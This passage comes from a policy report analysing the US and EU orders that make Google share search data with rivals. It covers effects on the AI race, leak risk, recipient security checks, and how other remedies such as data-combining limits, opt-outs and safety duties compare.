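The orders may not weaken Google's hold on search very much. Judge Mehta discussed an estimate in which Google's data moved Bing's market share by only about 1%, but Bing already had a good search engine. A chatbot company with a small index might gain more, because the data would help it learn which pages to collect as well as how to rank them.

OpenAI could be one of the main beneficiaries of sharing, and its models were already ahead of Google's in late 2026. In the race model described earlier, the race becomes safer as the leader's advantage grows. Sharing could therefore make the race safer, contrary to what a competition sceptic might expect, because it would help a leader in AI at the expense of a company behind it. However, if OpenAI and Anthropic both received the data, their race would stay about as close as before.

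The shared data would probably add little to AI models' most dangerous abilities. The EU decision forbids recipients to train general-purpose models on it. They may use it to improve the search results that a chatbot reads. This could make the chatbot's answers more accurate, but it could also help an AI agent used by a criminal, although the Commission's test for rare words should remove some of the most specialised queries from the data.

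No such rule covers training on the American data, so that data could strengthen AI developers in more ways. A company might use real searches and clicks to teach a chatbot what people mean by a vague question. That would make the chatbot a better assistant, but probably not much more capable of causing a catastrophe.

Sharing increases the number of companies that could leak sensitive records. Suppose Google and ten recipients each have a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak rises from 1% to about 10.5%. But the recipients' copies contain no accounts or long search histories, so a leak from one of them should do less harm. If it did a twentieth as much harm as a leak of Google's full records, the expected harm would rise by half.

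These numbers depend on the anonymisation working. If a thief could reconnect people's searches, each copy would be nearly as sensitive as the original, and expected harm would be close to 11 times as high. The privacy dispute is therefore the most important safety question about the two orders.

Google could have kept the records in one place by letting rivals work with them on Google's computers. The Commission rejected this, partly because its experts had waited weeks for proper access to Google's system. The arrangement would also have made rivals depend on Google while they built products to compete with it.

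Sharing data with rivals also doesn't reduce what Google knows about anyone. Google would still have every search, linked to the person who made it, along with their email and location if they use those services. Someone who fears that a platform company could manipulate or spy on people would have as much reason to worry about Google as before.

### What the security checks look for

Both orders require screening before a company gets any data. In the US, the governments that brought the case approve each company, using security standards that the expert committee recommends. Judge Mehta insisted on yearly renewal because audits review past conduct, and a company might have misused the data long before anyone had a reason to investigate. Google had warned him that "the incentives for mischief" would be enormous.

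In the EU, Google first screens applicants using criteria the Commission wrote. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search service there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity risk. One sign of such a country is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so its AI developers would probably fail this test.

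Every recipient then needs a report from an independent auditor before it gets access, another within six months, and one every year after that. The recipient must keep the data encrypted and separate from its other data, so that nobody can search the two together. Its staff can't copy any of the data to their own computers, and the company must log everyone who uses it.

These checks cover the security of the data. Neither order requires a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. The closest requirement is an EU rule that a company training any model on the data must check before release that the model doesn't repeat people's searches in a way that could identify them. A company could pass every check and still release a chatbot that helps criminals. Mistral, whose chatbot the Commission mentions as a competitor to Google's, had the lowest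 score of the nine companies in the July 2026 safety ratings.

The expert committee in the US has unusually broad access. Google must let its members interview staff, inspect documents and study source code, and must pay for their work. The committee can include AI specialists, but its job is to make sure Google obeys the judgment. A member who found a safety problem in Gemini could tell the court and the governments involved, but not the public, and the judgment gives the committee no power to delay a release.

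A regulator could also make access to the data depend on AI safety. This would put some pressure on developers, but only those that want the data, and they could do without it if the conditions were too demanding. Letting Google apply the safety test would be unwise, because it could use a vague standard to reject its strongest rivals. An independent body would have to apply it, but competition authorities don't usually employ people who know how to test AI models.

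### Other remedies and the links they cut

The argument that platform data makes a company dangerous has several links, and each remedy cuts a different one.

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Main danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data with rivals | From exclusive data to a lasting lead | Unsafe models at any company, including the recipients |
| Limits on combining data across services | From separate records to detailed personal profiles | Powerful models that need no profiles |
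| Opt-outs from training | From people's posts and chats to better models | Models trained on everyone else's data |
| Safety duties for all powerful models | From a capable model to a harmful accident or crime | One company's power over a market or over people |

Limits on combining data would help most against manipulation and surveillance. If a company can't connect a person's messages with their location and their conversations with an assistant, it can't easily work out who is about to talk to a journalist. These limits would hardly slow AI development, because a company can still learn from what millions of people do without knowing who they are. They could also make it easier for customers to leave an assistant, since it would have less information about each of them without records from the company's other services.

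The EU's existing limit on combining personal data has two weaknesses. The court in Cologne interpreted it narrowly, allowing Meta to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training dataset. The limit also applies only to gatekeepers, so a laboratory that isn't one can build similar profiles when users connect their email and calendars to its assistant. Stricter limits would make it harder to catch fraudsters and protect children, because companies combine data for those purposes too.

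Opt-outs let individuals protect themselves, but they do little to slow a company down unless very many people use them. The learning curves described earlier give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a model learns a task entirely from user data, and its error falls as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.1.

| Who is in the training data | Share of data left | Rise in error |
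|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the 5% who object | 95% | 0.5% |
| Half of all users | 50% | 7% |
| Only the 5% who agree when asked | 5% | 35% |

Asking people for consent would affect the model far more than letting them object, even if their opinions about training were the same in both cases. But a company that lost most of its users' data could replace some of it with licensed, synthetic or paid-for data, so the effect would probably be smaller.

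Of these remedies, only safety duties directly affect the chance that a fault gets past a company's checks. They would apply regardless of where a model's abilities came from, covering both a model trained on Facebook posts and one that learned hacking from automatically graded exercises. Several of the most serious incidents in 2026 happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, and sharing Google's data would not have prevented them. The new state laws on frontier AI impose safety duties, although they mostly require companies to plan and report.

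The EU has also begun to apply duties based on the size of a service's audience. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, and on August 31, 2026, according to PPC Land, the Commission designated the service a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Companies with this designation must assess and reduce certain risks to the public, such as threats to elections and children. The duty will apply to OpenAI whether or not it receives Google's data.

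Safety duties would also make data sharing less risky if they required every recipient to test its models properly and an outside inspector to check the results. A regulator would then have less reason to worry that sharing might strengthen a careless developer. The regulator would still need the privacy rules, because someone could steal the search records used to improve a model even if the model passed every safety test.
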